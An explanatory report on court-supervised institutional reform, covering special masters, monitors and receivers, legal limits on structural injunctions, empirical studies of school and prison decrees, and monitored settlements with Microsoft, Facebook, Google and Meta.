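A special master is an officer of the court who can hold hearings, find facts and recommend orders, which only the judge can issue. Some masters help to write the plan, and others, like Nathan, oversee it afterwards. They also settle many disputes informally before they reach the judge. The appeals court in *Ruiz* thought Judge Justice had given his masters too much power, and said a master was not a "roving district court". It required him to judge their findings afresh unless they had held a hearing with proper notice, so that the state could challenge what a guard or prisoner had told them in private.

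A monitor usually has a narrower job and only visits the institution, examines its records and reports whether it is complying. The parties often choose the monitor and set out the monitor's powers in a consent decree. The monitor can't order the institution to do anything, but the plaintiffs can take a report of violations to the judge. The titles overlap in practice, so the terms of someone's appointment are a better guide to their powers than their title.

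A receiver goes much further and takes over from the managers. Within limits the court sets, a receiver can hire and fire staff, spend the budget and sign contracts. In 1975 a federal judge put South Boston High School into receivership, taking it away from the city's School Committee, which had resisted desegregation. In 1979 another judge took Alabama's prisons away from the state's Board of Corrections and made the new governor, Fob James, the receiver. Judges treat receivership as a last resort. A receiver has to work with much the same staff and buildings as the old managers, and generally still depends on the legislature for money.

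### Whether judges know enough

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that courts could handle such problems. In his view, a judge's decision is legitimate because everyone it affects can present evidence and arguments about a definite question. Fuller (1978) argues in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that this becomes impossible with "polycentric" problems, which have many interlocking parts. His first example is a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it gets the Renoir, so the museums cannot argue about one painting at a time. He compares such problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

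If a judge orders a full prison to give each prisoner 60 square feet instead of 40, the building can hold a third fewer people. The state must then release the rest, move them to county jails or build more prisons, and each choice affects people who have no lawyer in the case. When Judge William Wayne Justice ordered Texas to stop putting three or four men in a cell, the state put up tents, let more prisoners out on temporary release and gave more time off for good behaviour.

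Fuller conceded that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements, so the question is when they become too important. He thought that only management and bargaining could solve heavily polycentric problems. A structural injunction uses both, since the parties bargain over the plan and officials manage it under supervision. But Fuller also feared that judges who do this draw on the moral authority that courts earned through ordinary judging, and could use it up. Fiss replied in a 1979 article, *The Forms of Justice*, that the main purpose of courts is to give meaning to public values such as equality, not to settle private quarrels.

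In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, studied four areas where federal courts had made policy. He argued that judges see problems one case at a time, are badly placed to discover facts about society and have no regular way to review their policies. In one of his cases, a judge ordered the schools in Washington, D.C. to spend the same amount on teachers for each pupil, assuming that this would help children learn. Officials complied largely by moving teachers of special subjects from school to school. In *Decreeing Organizational Change* (1983), Horowitz added that judges overlook the informal relationships that hold an organisation together, and that their decrees have capricious effects on public budgets. The building tenders in Texas were part of such an informal system. To do without them, the state had to hire more guards and find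 a new way to classify its prisoners.

Howard (1978) objects in *Review of "The Courts and Social Policy," by Donald L. Horowitz* that Horowitz chose cases that had gone wrong and never compared courts with legislatures or agencies, which also misjudge problems and lose control of their subordinates. Chayes thinks courts may have some advantages in gathering information. Each side has a strong reason to find evidence and to attack the other's, and the judge can appoint experts and hears information that has not passed through layers of officials with something to hide. But Chayes admits that a judge has little basis for deciding whether prisons deserve money more than other public services do.

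Feeley and Rubin defend the judges more boldly. They accept that judges were making policy and argue that this is a normal part of modern government. The judges could borrow many of their standards for prisons from the American Correctional Association and the federal prison service. This is a good answer to the charge that judges don't know what a decent prison looks like, but a weaker answer to the charge that they don't know how to reform a bad one.

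### Whether decrees displace elected officials

Even if judges know enough to run a school or prison, critics ask why they should decide how to do it rather than the voters' representatives. In *Democracy by Decree*, the law professors Sandler and Schoenbrod argue that many decrees hand ordinary policy to a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers, court appointees and middle-ranking officials. Sandler (2005) told a Senate committee that this group trades demands until it has a detailed plan, much of which has nothing to do with the original violation. In one of his examples, a legal duty to provide health care to eligible children can grow into a duty to search for them by telephone, post and home visits.

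The plan then binds officials who had no part in it. In 2009, New York City was still subject to decrees more than 30 years old on special education and the Rikers Island jails, according to City Journal's *Free from Decree*. A new mayor who wanted to change such a decree had to persuade the plaintiffs' lawyers or the judge, and the lawyers could ask for new promises in return.

By Sandler and Schoenbrod's own account, officials agreed to many of these decrees. City Journal's *Government by Decree* noted in 1994 that every recent mayor of New York had condemned decrees and then consented to more. A prison director who wants more guards may welcome a court order to hire them, because the legislature will then find it harder to refuse the money. Consent answers the complaint that judges forced decrees on unwilling officials, but it doesn't help voters who elect someone else four years later.

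Constitutional rights are also meant to protect people whom the majority would neglect. Prisoners generally cannot vote, and black families in the segregated South had little power over the school boards that excluded their children. Sabel and Simon argue that courts are justified in unsettling an institution when it has persistently failed in its legal duties and ordinary politics has not corrected it. This argument is strongest for the early school and prison cases and weaker for decrees on how a city should carry out a federal programme, which mainly concern Sandler and Schoenbrod. They too accept that courts must sometimes intervene to protect legal rights.

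### From detailed commands to goals

Sabel and Simon think critics often attack a kind of decree that judges were already abandoning. Early decrees tried to list everything an institution must do, and judges measured compliance against the list. Later decrees more often set goals and let officials choose how to meet them. They also required officials to measure their progress and revise the plan with the people it affected.

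Federal courts used similar methods to reorganise institutions for people with mental disabilities, and these cases provide the best illustrations. A 1972 decree for Alabama specified floor space, hot water temperature and staffing for 35 kinds of job. It also required six hours of training a day for every resident. Some severely disabled residents could not benefit from so much training and found it unpleasant or demeaning, but when officials asked to change the rule five years later, the judge refused. A 2001 plan for Washington, D.C. expressly avoided detailed instructions and left final policy decisions to officials. Its measures still fell short of its ambitions, because they covered whether staff had followed the procedures for reporting injuries but not the number of injuries.

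*Courts As Institutional Reformers* defends these newer decrees by comparing them with bankruptcy, in which a court can make a failing company reorganise without running it.

In prisons the shift was more modest. Courts in Hawaii and Pennsylvania had the parties and their experts write general standards and set up bodies to monitor compliance. But the public was reluctant to give prisoners a say in how prisons are run, and Sabel and Simon found that administrators had mostly avoided publishing data on their performance. A decree that sets goals also depends on officials who are willing to pursue them. In Arkansas, Henley began by asking the state for its own plan, but the court eventually had to limit the number of days prisoners could be held in isolation.

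### Tying the order to the violation

The Supreme Court set its first major limit on structural injunctions in *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974). A judge had found Detroit's schools unlawfully segregated. Nearly two-thirds of the city's pupils were black, and he thought no plan confined to Detroit could integrate them, so he ordered one that would include 53 suburban districts. The Supreme Court rejected the multi-district plan by five votes to four, because nobody had proved that the suburbs had broken the law or that Detroit's violation had caused segregation outside the city. The majority also wanted to protect local control of schools and feared the judge would become, in effect, the superintendent of the whole area. The dissenters replied that white families could now escape integration by moving across the city boundary.

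A judge in Kansas City tried to attract suburban pupils without ordering the suburbs to do anything. He approved specialised schools, with facilities that included a planetarium and a 25-acre farm, and raised the pay of almost all the district's employees. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995), the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that he had gone too far. The violation was within the city's district, so he could not design the remedy to draw children from outside it. He also could not make the state keep paying just because test scores were below the national average, since many things besides past segregation affect them.

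In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to prisons. A judge in Arizona had found that prisoners could not get adequate legal help, and his order set the opening hours of prison libraries, the qualifications of librarians and the contents of a video course on legal research. The Court noted that he had identified only two prisoners whose cases had suffered, which could not justify reorganising libraries throughout the state. The majority reasoned that courts exist to help people who have been harmed or soon will be, while the political branches shape institutions. According to Sabel and Simon, all nine justices agreed that the order went too far.

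### Changing and ending a decree

Other rulings made decrees easier to change. In 1979 officials in Boston had agreed to build a new jail with a separate cell for each prisoner. The number of prisoners then grew much faster than planned, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The lower courts refused, relying on an old rule that a defendant must show a "grievous wrong" to escape a decree. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court replaced this rule with a more flexible test. Officials must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and the new terms must be suited to that change. The Court reasoned that such decrees last a long time and affect the public as well as the parties. But officials could not rewrite a decree simply because it promised more than the Constitution required, and they usually could not rely on changes they had expected when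 they signed it.

The Prison Litigation Reform Act went much further. Congress wanted to reduce the number of prisoners' lawsuits and stop judges from managing prisons in detail. Under the Act, an order about prison conditions must extend no further than necessary to correct the violation and must use the least intrusive means. A judge must find that the order meets these requirements even if both sides agree to it, so a prison director can no longer bind the state to a generous consent decree by signing it. Only a panel of three judges can order a state to reduce its prison population, and only after a milder order has failed. A panel later issued such an order to California, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Brown v. Plata* (2011).

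Congress also restricted special masters in prison cases. The federal courts, rather than the state, must pay them, and the judge must consider every six months whether they are still needed. Masters may not communicate privately with either side.

Either side can ask to end an order two years after the judge issues it. The judge must then end it unless it is still needed to correct a current violation. Under *Rufo*, officials had to show that circumstances had changed, but under the Act, prisoners often have to prove their case again. This rule prevents a decree from outliving its purpose, but it can also end one that is working. If guards have stopped beating prisoners because a monitor is watching, the state can argue that there is no longer a violation and that the monitor should leave.

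The Act does not cover schools, but *Horne v. Flores* (2009) applied a similar approach to decrees in other fields. In 2000 a federal court found that Arizona was failing to help children who spoke little English, and it later ordered the state to spend more on them. In 2006 the state's superintendent of education asked for relief, arguing that Arizona now met its legal duty in other ways, including a new method of teaching English and higher spending on schools generally. The lower courts refused, largely because the state had still not provided the money as ordered. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they should have considered whether Arizona now complied with the federal law by other means, in which case the order had served its purpose.

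Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion cited the book *Democracy by Decree* and stressed that old decrees can constrain newly elected officials. Justice Stephen Breyer also cited the book in his dissent, but he thought that the lower courts had already considered the changes in Arizona and that the case had always been about money. Kelley's *Saving 60(b)(5)* describes a "steady unraveling" of the protections that once kept governments from escaping such decrees.

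## What court supervision changed in schools and prisons

Judges supervised some school districts and prison systems for decades, which gave researchers time to study the results. The effects are hard to measure because courts usually step in where conditions are worst. A prison system under court order may have more deaths than other systems even if the order has saved many lives. Comparing the same system before and after an order can instead overstate the benefit, since conditions bad enough to provoke a lawsuit may improve a little anyway.

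Most of the better studies compare changes over time in places with and without court orders. Suppose deaths fall from 5 to 3 per 1,000 prisoners in states under court order, and from 3 to 2 in other states over the same years. The states under court order still have the higher death rate, but it fell by one more death per 1,000, and researchers would credit the orders with that extra fall. They have to assume that without the orders, the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly.

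### Integration after *Brown*

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, achieved almost nothing until Congress and the executive supported it. In the 1963–64 school year, only 1.2% of black children in the 11 states of the old Confederacy attended school with any white children. The share reached 32% in 1968–69 and 91% in 1972–73. The Civil Rights Project's *Brown at 60* (2014) reports that nine years after the ruling, the great majority of southern districts had done nothing to desegregate.

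*Southern Schools*, by Frankenberg, Siegel‐Hawley and colleagues, explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination in any school district that received federal money. Federal aid to schools grew sharply the next year, so southern districts had much more to lose by discriminating.

Rosenberg's figures, which count a black child with a single white schoolmate as integrated, are strong evidence that *Brown* alone did not integrate southern schools. They are weaker evidence that courts didn't matter later, because the largest increase in integration followed the *Green* decision of 1968, when the Supreme Court demanded desegregation plans that worked. *Paying for Progress* (2010), by Elizabeth Cascio and three other economists, compared southern districts that stood to lose different amounts of federal money. Districts with more money at stake in 1966 were more likely to desegregate,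 but only just enough to keep it. Later court orders did more to bring black and white children into the same schools.

### Effects on pupils

*Desegregation and Black Dropout Rates* (Guryan, 2004) used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to compare school districts that desegregated during the 1970s with districts that did so earlier or later. Desegregation plans reduced the share of black pupils who dropped out of high school by two to three percentage points, and Guryan found no significant change among white pupils. An earlier version of the paper attributed about half of the decade's fall in black dropout rates to desegregation. Guryan also warned that some districts with unusually high dropout rates in 1970 might have improved without a plan, which would inflate his larger estimates.

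In *Long-run Impacts of School Desegregation & School Quality on Adult Attainments* (2011), Johnson followed children born between 1945 and 1968 into adulthood, and a later revision extended the data to 2013. Courts issued their first desegregation orders at different times in different places, so black children of the same age could spend very different numbers of years in desegregated schools. Each extra year raised black men's annual earnings by roughly 5%, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of School Desegregation and School Quality* (2011). Johnson also found better adult health among black people and no effect on white people.

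Twelve years at 5% a year would compound to an increase of about 80%, which is hard to believe. The estimate is therefore more reliable for a difference of a few years than for a whole childhood. Johnson's results suggest that much of the benefit came from smaller classes and higher spending per pupil, so a court that mixed pupils without raising spending might have achieved less.

Johnson relied on a survey of a few thousand families. Anstreicher, Fletcher and Thompson, in *The Long Run Impacts of Court-Ordered Desegregation*, used much larger census samples linked to people's counties of birth. They too found that black children who were young when an order began did better as adults than those who were older, but they found little effect outside the South.

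### After the school orders ended

Of 480 school districts with at least 2,000 pupils that were under an integration order in 1991, 214 had been released by 2010, according to Chalkbeat's *When school districts resegregate, more black and Hispanic students drop out*. Sean Reardon and colleagues found in *Brown Fades* (2012) that segregation gradually increased in the released districts compared with those still under order, especially in the South and in elementary schools.

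Judges are supposed to release districts that have complied, so released districts may differ from the rest in other ways. *The End of Court-Ordered Desegregation* (Lutz, 2011) reduced this problem by studying releases that followed three Supreme Court rulings in the early 1990s, which gave many districts a new reason to seek release at about the same time. It too found a moderate rise in segregation. Black pupils outside the South became more likely to drop out, but the study found no such change in the South. According to Chalkbeat, a study by David Liebowitz found immediate and lasting increases in dropout rates among black and Hispanic pupils.

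Schools are still less segregated than they were in the 1950s. In 2022, 10% of black pupils attended schools where more than 90% of their schoolmates were also black, down from 23% in 2000, according to The Hechinger Report's *7 realities for Black students in America, 70 years after Brown*. The share fell partly because the Hispanic population grew. Segregation between black and white pupils, however, has risen slightly since the early 1990s.

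The federal government is now trying to end some of the remaining desegregation orders. In April 2025 the Justice Department and the state of Louisiana jointly dismissed a 1966 case against the schools of Plaquemines Parish. In 1975 a judge had planned to watch the district for one more year, but he died, and nothing happened in the case for half a century. In January 2026 another judge accepted a similar request for DeSoto Parish. A third judge had refused such a request for Concordia Parish and offered the district a hearing to prove it had dismantled its segregated system. The government appealed that decision.

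School districts have traditionally had to prove this before a court releases them, but a joint dismissal ends the case without that proof. Ending the Plaquemines order may change little in classrooms there, because nobody was enforcing it. But while an order is open, families can take a complaint to the same court without starting a new lawsuit.

### Overcrowding suits and crime

The best-known study of prison orders, Levitt's *The Effect of Prison Population Size on Crime Rates* (1996), used them mainly to estimate how much crime a prison place prevents. Comparing crime rates with prison populations can't show this, because more crime fills prisons while fuller prisons may also prevent crime. Levitt looked instead for changes in prison populations that crime had not caused, and found them in 12 states where courts had put the entire prison system under order.

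Prison populations in those 12 states grew more slowly for two or three years after a ruling. Levitt estimated that each one-person reduction in the prison population led to about 15 more crimes a year. In an earlier version, Levitt valued the harm from those crimes at about $45,000, compared with about $30,000 to keep someone in prison for a year. These estimates hold only if the lawsuits affected crime solely by changing the number of prisoners. Eight of the 12 states were in the South, so the results may not apply to the rest of the country.

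A more recent study found a similar harm from court orders on local jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences. *How Court Mitigation of Jail Overcrowding Affects Homicides* (Boylan, 2025) found that orders issued between 1970 and 1988 cut jail populations by 21% but raised homicide rates outside jails by 15%. Relieving crowding by reducing the number of prisoners may therefore shift some of the harm to people who are not part of the case.

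### Spending and deaths in prison

Boylan and Mocan's *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* (2014) examined whether court orders improved prisons. It studied 12 states with system-wide orders, including Texas and Arkansas, using data from 1951 to 2006. Four years before an order, these states spent about 72% as much per prisoner as other states, after allowing for differences in income. Two years after the order, they spent about 102% as much.

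After accounting for other differences between states, Boylan and Mocan estimated that a court order raised yearly running costs per prisoner by 27% and reduced the death rate by 20%, or about six deaths a year in an average state. The number of prisoners per resident fell by 12%, and they found no sign that states had moved prisoners into local jails.

Most of these gains came early, and seven of the 12 states were already under court order by 1979. After 1980, orders raised running costs by only about 16% and had no detectable effect on the number of prisoners. The estimated reduction in deaths also almost disappears, although that estimate is imprecise. At about the same time, civil rights groups and the Justice Department became less willing to back prisoners' suits. Judges may also have dealt with the worst prisons first.

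States paid for the improvement with money that would otherwise have gone to other poor people. State revenue did not rise under the orders, and cash welfare payments fell by about 22%. After courts released the states from the orders, prison spending stayed higher and welfare payments stayed lower. A judge who hears only from prisoners and prison officials could easily miss the welfare cuts.

### Whether court orders built more prisons

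In *If You Build It, They Will Fill It*, Guetzkow and Schoon (2015) object that system-wide orders make up only about 15% of overcrowding cases. They gathered 80 cases from 41 states and compared changes in 49 states between 1971 and 1996. Prisoners won some relief in 70 of the 80 cases.

Researchers found that court action did not reduce the number of people entering prison or increase the number leaving. States spent more on building prisons instead. This spending rose by about $3.23 per resident over the two years after a court acted, compared with an average of $7.71 a year. Yet crowding did not fall over the next five years.

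Guetzkow and Schoon found a small fall in measured crowding in the year of a court action. The fall came entirely from increases in the prisons' official capacity, probably because officials had reclassified single cells as double ones. In Florida, officials raised the official number of beds by putting cots in wooden shacks where nobody slept. The state began a building programme in 1987, 13 years after the main ruling against it, and added about 30,000 beds in five years. By then it had a governor who was tough on crime and a surge of drug convictions, so it might have built the prisons without a lawsuit.

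The evidence that lawsuits led states to imprison more people is weaker than the title of Guetzkow and Schoon's paper suggests. For 1982 to 1996, they estimated an increase of 2.7 prisoners per 100,000 residents four years after a court action, but a result that large could fairly easily be due to chance. Over the longer period, the extra building explained an increase of only about half a prisoner per 100,000, while the imprisonment rate was growing by about 11 per 100,000 a year.

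Their findings also conflict less with Boylan and Mocan's than they appear to, because figures on crowding were available only from 1982, and Boylan and Mocan also found no effect on prison populations after 1980. Early orders against whole prison systems probably reduced the number of prisoners, while later, narrower orders mostly led states to build more prison space.

### *Brown v. Plata*

In 2001, California prisoners sued over inadequate medical care in the case that became *Brown v. Plata*. The state settled in 2002 and promised to reform its prisons a few at a time. After three years, no prison had succeeded, according to Prison Legal News' *Ninth Circuit Rebuffs California's Attempt to Terminate CDCR Medical Receivership*. Judge Thelton Henderson found in 2005 that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days, and in 2006 he put a receiver in charge of medical care.

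The first receiver, Robert Sillen, served less than two years. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plata v. Newsom* records that the court replaced him with J. Clark Kelso in January 2008 and that Kelso still held the post in June 2026. Neither man could decide how many people the state imprisoned. Prisons designed for about 80,000 people held roughly 156,000. In one prison, staff kept up to 50 sick men waiting as long as five hours in a 12-by-20-foot cage.

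The prisoners' lawyers therefore asked a three-judge panel to limit the number of prisoners. California was in a financial crisis, and the panel said it would be reluctant to make the state spend more on prisons at the expense of schools, health care and the poor. In 2009 it ordered the state to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what the prisons were designed to hold. The prisoners had asked for 130%, and a state review panel had thought 145% workable.

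The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011 by five votes to four. California then had to release tens of thousands of prisoners or house them elsewhere. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent of "a grim roster of victims".

From October 2011, a new state law sent most people convicted of less serious felonies to county jails instead of state prisons. The prison population fell by about 27,000 in a year, while county jails gained roughly one person for every three the prisons lost. The total number of people in custody therefore fell, but the jails became more crowded, and prisoners' lawyers sued some counties over medical care there. The state met the limit in early 2015, after voters had also reduced the penalties for several theft and drug offences.

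The economists Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael found no clear effect of the 2011 law on violent crime, but car theft rose by roughly one theft a year for each person no longer behind bars. This is far below Levitt's figure of 15 crimes, perhaps because California was imprisoning many more low-risk people by 2011 than states had in the 1970s and 1980s. California also chose whom to move based on the seriousness of their crimes.

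The number of lives the case saved is harder to estimate. Reviewers counted 66 preventable or possibly preventable deaths in 2006, 68 in 2007, 66 in 2008 and 46 in 2009. The 2009 fall came before the limit on prisoners took effect, so the receiver may have contributed to it. But a single year is weak evidence, and the count depends on the reviewers' judgement.

The receivership also made at least one disastrous mistake. In May 2020, its medical staff and the prison authorities transferred prisoners from a prison with a COVID-19 outbreak to San Quentin without having tested many of them recently. The outbreak that followed at San Quentin killed 28 prisoners and a staff member.

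More recently, the prisons have expanded treatment for drug addiction. Kelso (2026), in *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*, counts 19,665 patients receiving addiction medication. Overdose deaths in the prisons fell from 2023 to 2024, and early figures suggest another fall in 2025. These are the receiver's own figures, without a comparison group, and overdose deaths also fell outside prisons in those years.

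California is regaining control of medical care in its prisons one prison at a time. *Order Modifying Receivership Transition Plan* (Henderson, 2015) describes an arrangement in which the receiver delegates care to the state but can take it back, and court experts and the state's Inspector General assess its quality. By June 2026 the receiver, Kelso, had delegated care at 31 prisons, three of which had since closed, and still controlled it at three others.

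The state can regain control of a prison's medical care despite a poor inspection. In March 2026, the federal receiver, J. Clark Kelso, returned control of medical care at the California Health Care Facility, which treats some of the sickest prisoners, to the state. The Inspector General rated the facility's care inadequate on both measures in the same reporting period.

A companion case about mental health care has lasted even longer. In 2025 the court chose Colette Peters, a former head of the federal prison service, to fix that care (Los Angeles Times, *Colette Peters tapped to fix California prison mental health care*, 2025). Her team spent much of its first quarter visiting prisons and meeting staff, prisoners and lawyers (*Receiver's First Quarterly Report*, 2026).

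### Rikers Island and Arizona

New York City agreed to a consent decree in 2015 to reduce guards' use of force in its jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. A monitor reported on the jails for years but could not make the city comply. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt for violating 18 terms of the decree, and found that the rates of force, other violence, self-harm and deaths were higher than when the decree began.

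In May 2025, after a decade of monitoring had not changed the jails, Swain decided to appoint a "remediation manager" who would answer to her and have many of a receiver's powers over the matters covered by the contempt ruling. The city's commissioner would keep control of everything else. In January 2026 she chose Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons. He has had less than a year to make changes.

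Arizona prisoners sued over health care in 2012. The state settled two years later and agreed to meet 103 performance measures. It repeatedly failed to meet them, and judges imposed fines of about $1.4 million in 2018 and $1.1 million in 2021. Judge Roslyn Silver then cancelled the settlement, held a trial and found the care unconstitutional. In April 2023 she issued a detailed injunction.

On February 19, 2026, Judge Silver ordered a receivership for medical care in Arizona prisons after nearly 15 years of litigation, according to Riley (2026), in *Federal judge orders takeover of Arizona prison health care system*. Clarke (2026), in *Federal Court Places Medical Care in Arizona Prisons Under Receivership*, calls this a "rare and drastic measure". The *Order Appointing Chambers Smith as Receiver* (2026), issued in July, requires the receiver to write a plan that responds to the court monitors'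 findings, with a schedule and measures of progress, and to revise it as necessary.

Arizona is still fighting the takeover. According to a headline listed with Prison Legal News' *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care*, the Supreme Court had turned down the state's appeal by November 2026, but the Ninth Circuit had granted a stay, which normally suspends an order while an appeal continues.

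### Conditions for lasting change

The best-supported finding is that court orders work better with allies in government. Southern schools integrated quickly only after Congress and the executive joined the courts. The effects of prison orders also weakened around the time federal support declined, although judges had by then dealt with many of the worst systems. Allies can also come from inside the institution, as in Florida, where the prison director was a defendant but welcomed the case because it helped him ask legislators for money.

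Money also seems to matter. Spending rose after court orders on prisons and stayed higher after the orders ended, and Johnson attributes part of the benefit of desegregation to school resources. But courts often ordered several changes at once, so researchers can't tell how much the money alone would have achieved.

The case for measurable goals rests on individual examples. California had a numerical limit on how many prisoners it could hold and eventually met it, while Arizona had 103 measures and failed. A number helps a judge recognise failure, but it doesn't make officials willing or able to succeed. Officials can also manipulate some numbers, as Florida did with its cots. California's limit was harder to evade because it was based on the number of people the prisons were designed to hold.

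Evidence on sanctions is even weaker. Texas improved its prisons after Judge Justice threatened fines of up to about $800,000 a day, but Arizona paid about $2.5 million in total and still did not comply. At the maximum rate, Texas would have owed more than that in four days, so the size of the threat may explain the difference. Judges punish the most stubborn defendants, so simply comparing sanctioned defendants with others would make sanctions look less effective than they are.

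Supervision can weaken while an order is still in force, as in Plaquemines, and conditions can worsen after supervision ends. The evidence of worsening is fairly good for schools, where several studies found more segregation after supervision ended, but much weaker for prisons. Boylan and Mocan cite reports that Tennessee's prisons lost staff and violated more health and safety rules once federal supervision ended.

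## Decrees with monitors at technology companies

Courts and regulators have supervised technology companies too, mostly under settlements. In a consent decree, the two sides agree on terms and a judge enters them as a court order, so a company that breaks them risks being held in contempt. Many decrees provide for a monitor, as the one for Rikers Island did.

A decree can require more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), reasoning that the obligations come from the parties' agreement. A company can therefore agree to terms that it might have defeated in court on free speech grounds.

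### Microsoft's technical committee

In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly in personal computer operating systems, but it reversed an order to split the company in two. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and several states, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the final judgment in November 2002. The judgment required Microsoft, among other things, to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchanged data with Microsoft's servers, so that rivals could build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's did.

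The Microsoft judgment created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could interview employees and inspect documents and source code. But the government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and the committee members could not testify. This may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk to them, but it also meant the government would have had to prove any breach from other sources.

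The protocols were useless to rivals without accurate documentation, and Microsoft struggled to write it. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them, and logged the errors. The judge could therefore track the number of unresolved problems. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but lasted until May 2011 because the documentation was so late.

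William Page and Seldon Childers, who studied the licensing programme, argued that it had become a huge engineering project with little sign of benefiting competition. The committee was good at finding out whether Microsoft had complied with the judgment, but it could not make the judgment's requirement useful.

### Facebook's assessors

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order, which became final in August 2012, was an agency order rather than a court decree, so the FTC would have to sue to obtain civil penalties if Facebook broke it. It required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme for 20 years and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired and paid the assessor, whom the FTC had to approve.

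The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed the data of a very large number of users to Cambridge Analytica. The public learned the scale of the transfer in 2018.

The privacy lawyer Megan Gray explained that year how such a report could be favourable. In these assessments, the company's managers state what controls they have, and the assessor checks the controls against those statements. If managers leave out a risk, the assessor may never test for it. Gray found that assessments under FTC orders often relied heavily on the company's own statements.

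In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. It also accepted a new 20-year order, which took effect in 2020. Assessors must now gather facts and test samples themselves, and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify compliance, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners, Chopra and Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that it did not change the company's business model, and so left its reasons for collecting data in place.

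The new assessor was more critical. In 2023 the FTC cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme, and proposed barring the company, by then called Meta, from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta replied that the FTC could not modify a consent order without the company's agreement, and that only the court that had approved the order had jurisdiction over it. If Meta is right, the regulator may have to start a new case to fix a 20-year order, even after a better monitor finds it inadequate.

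### Measuring an algorithm

A less famous settlement with Meta is closer to what a decree over an AI model might need, because it set a numerical target for an algorithm's results. The Justice Department alleged in 2022 that Meta's software used race and sex in selecting which users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a system to measure and reduce the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it.

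At first, nobody knew how small the difference could be. The agreement, published by the Justice Department, gave the parties until December 31, 2022 to report that they had agreed on compliance metrics. If they did, the settlement would run for four years. If the department decided the new system was inadequate, it could go back to court.

The parties announced their targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the difference between the users eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of advertisements measured by sex and 81% measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, would verify the results. In a simplified example, if half the eligible users were women, an advertisement would meet the 10% limit if women were 58% of the people who saw it, but not if they were 62%.

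The two-stage design meant that a judge did not have to guess what was technically possible. It also gave Meta an advantage in the negotiation, because its engineers knew far more than the government about how much further the difference could be reduced.

### The Google search order

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in online search. In his remedies decision of September 2025, he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for products including its search engine, Chrome and the Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The order lasts six years.

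Google did not consent to the order, so it is a litigated injunction, but the court took the idea of a technical committee from the Microsoft case. Members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security, and cannot have close ties to Google or its competitors. Google pays for their work. Much of the committee's job is to advise on protecting users' privacy when Google hands over data, because search records can reveal illnesses and debts.

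Google appealed in January 2026. The Justice Department and most of the states that had sued also appealed the next month, so the federal appeals court in Washington could loosen or tighten the order.

### Meta's judgment with the states

The largest decree of this kind came from a lawsuit that states filed against Meta in October 2023. They alleged that the company designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively, misled the public about the risks and unlawfully collected data from children under 13. A trial involving four of the states began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and the parties settled eight days later. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

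Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on August 26, the day the parties asked for it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Under the test set out in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by the state attorneys general and Meta, she had to decide whether the settlement was "fair, reasonable and equitable" and did not violate the law or public policy. She first pressed the lawyers on the details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. But both sides wanted her approval, and the users whose accounts would change were not parties.

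Her judgment covers the 29 states in the federal case. The agreement covers Washington, D.C., four territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. A state outside the federal case needs its own judgment before Meta has to pay it.

#### What Meta must change

Most of the new rules apply to users aged 13 to 17. By default, a teenager gets two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax these limits. Meta must also:

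- mute most notifications at night and during school hours
- interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day
- hide the number of likes
- block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- offer a chronological feed of posts from accounts the teenager follows
- respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

The drafters anticipated some evasions like those Apple found in its order on payment links. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours, but Meta may not suggest moving to either when a teenager reaches the limit. It also may not count a compilation of short clips as a long video. A teenager with several linked accounts gets one allowance for all of them.

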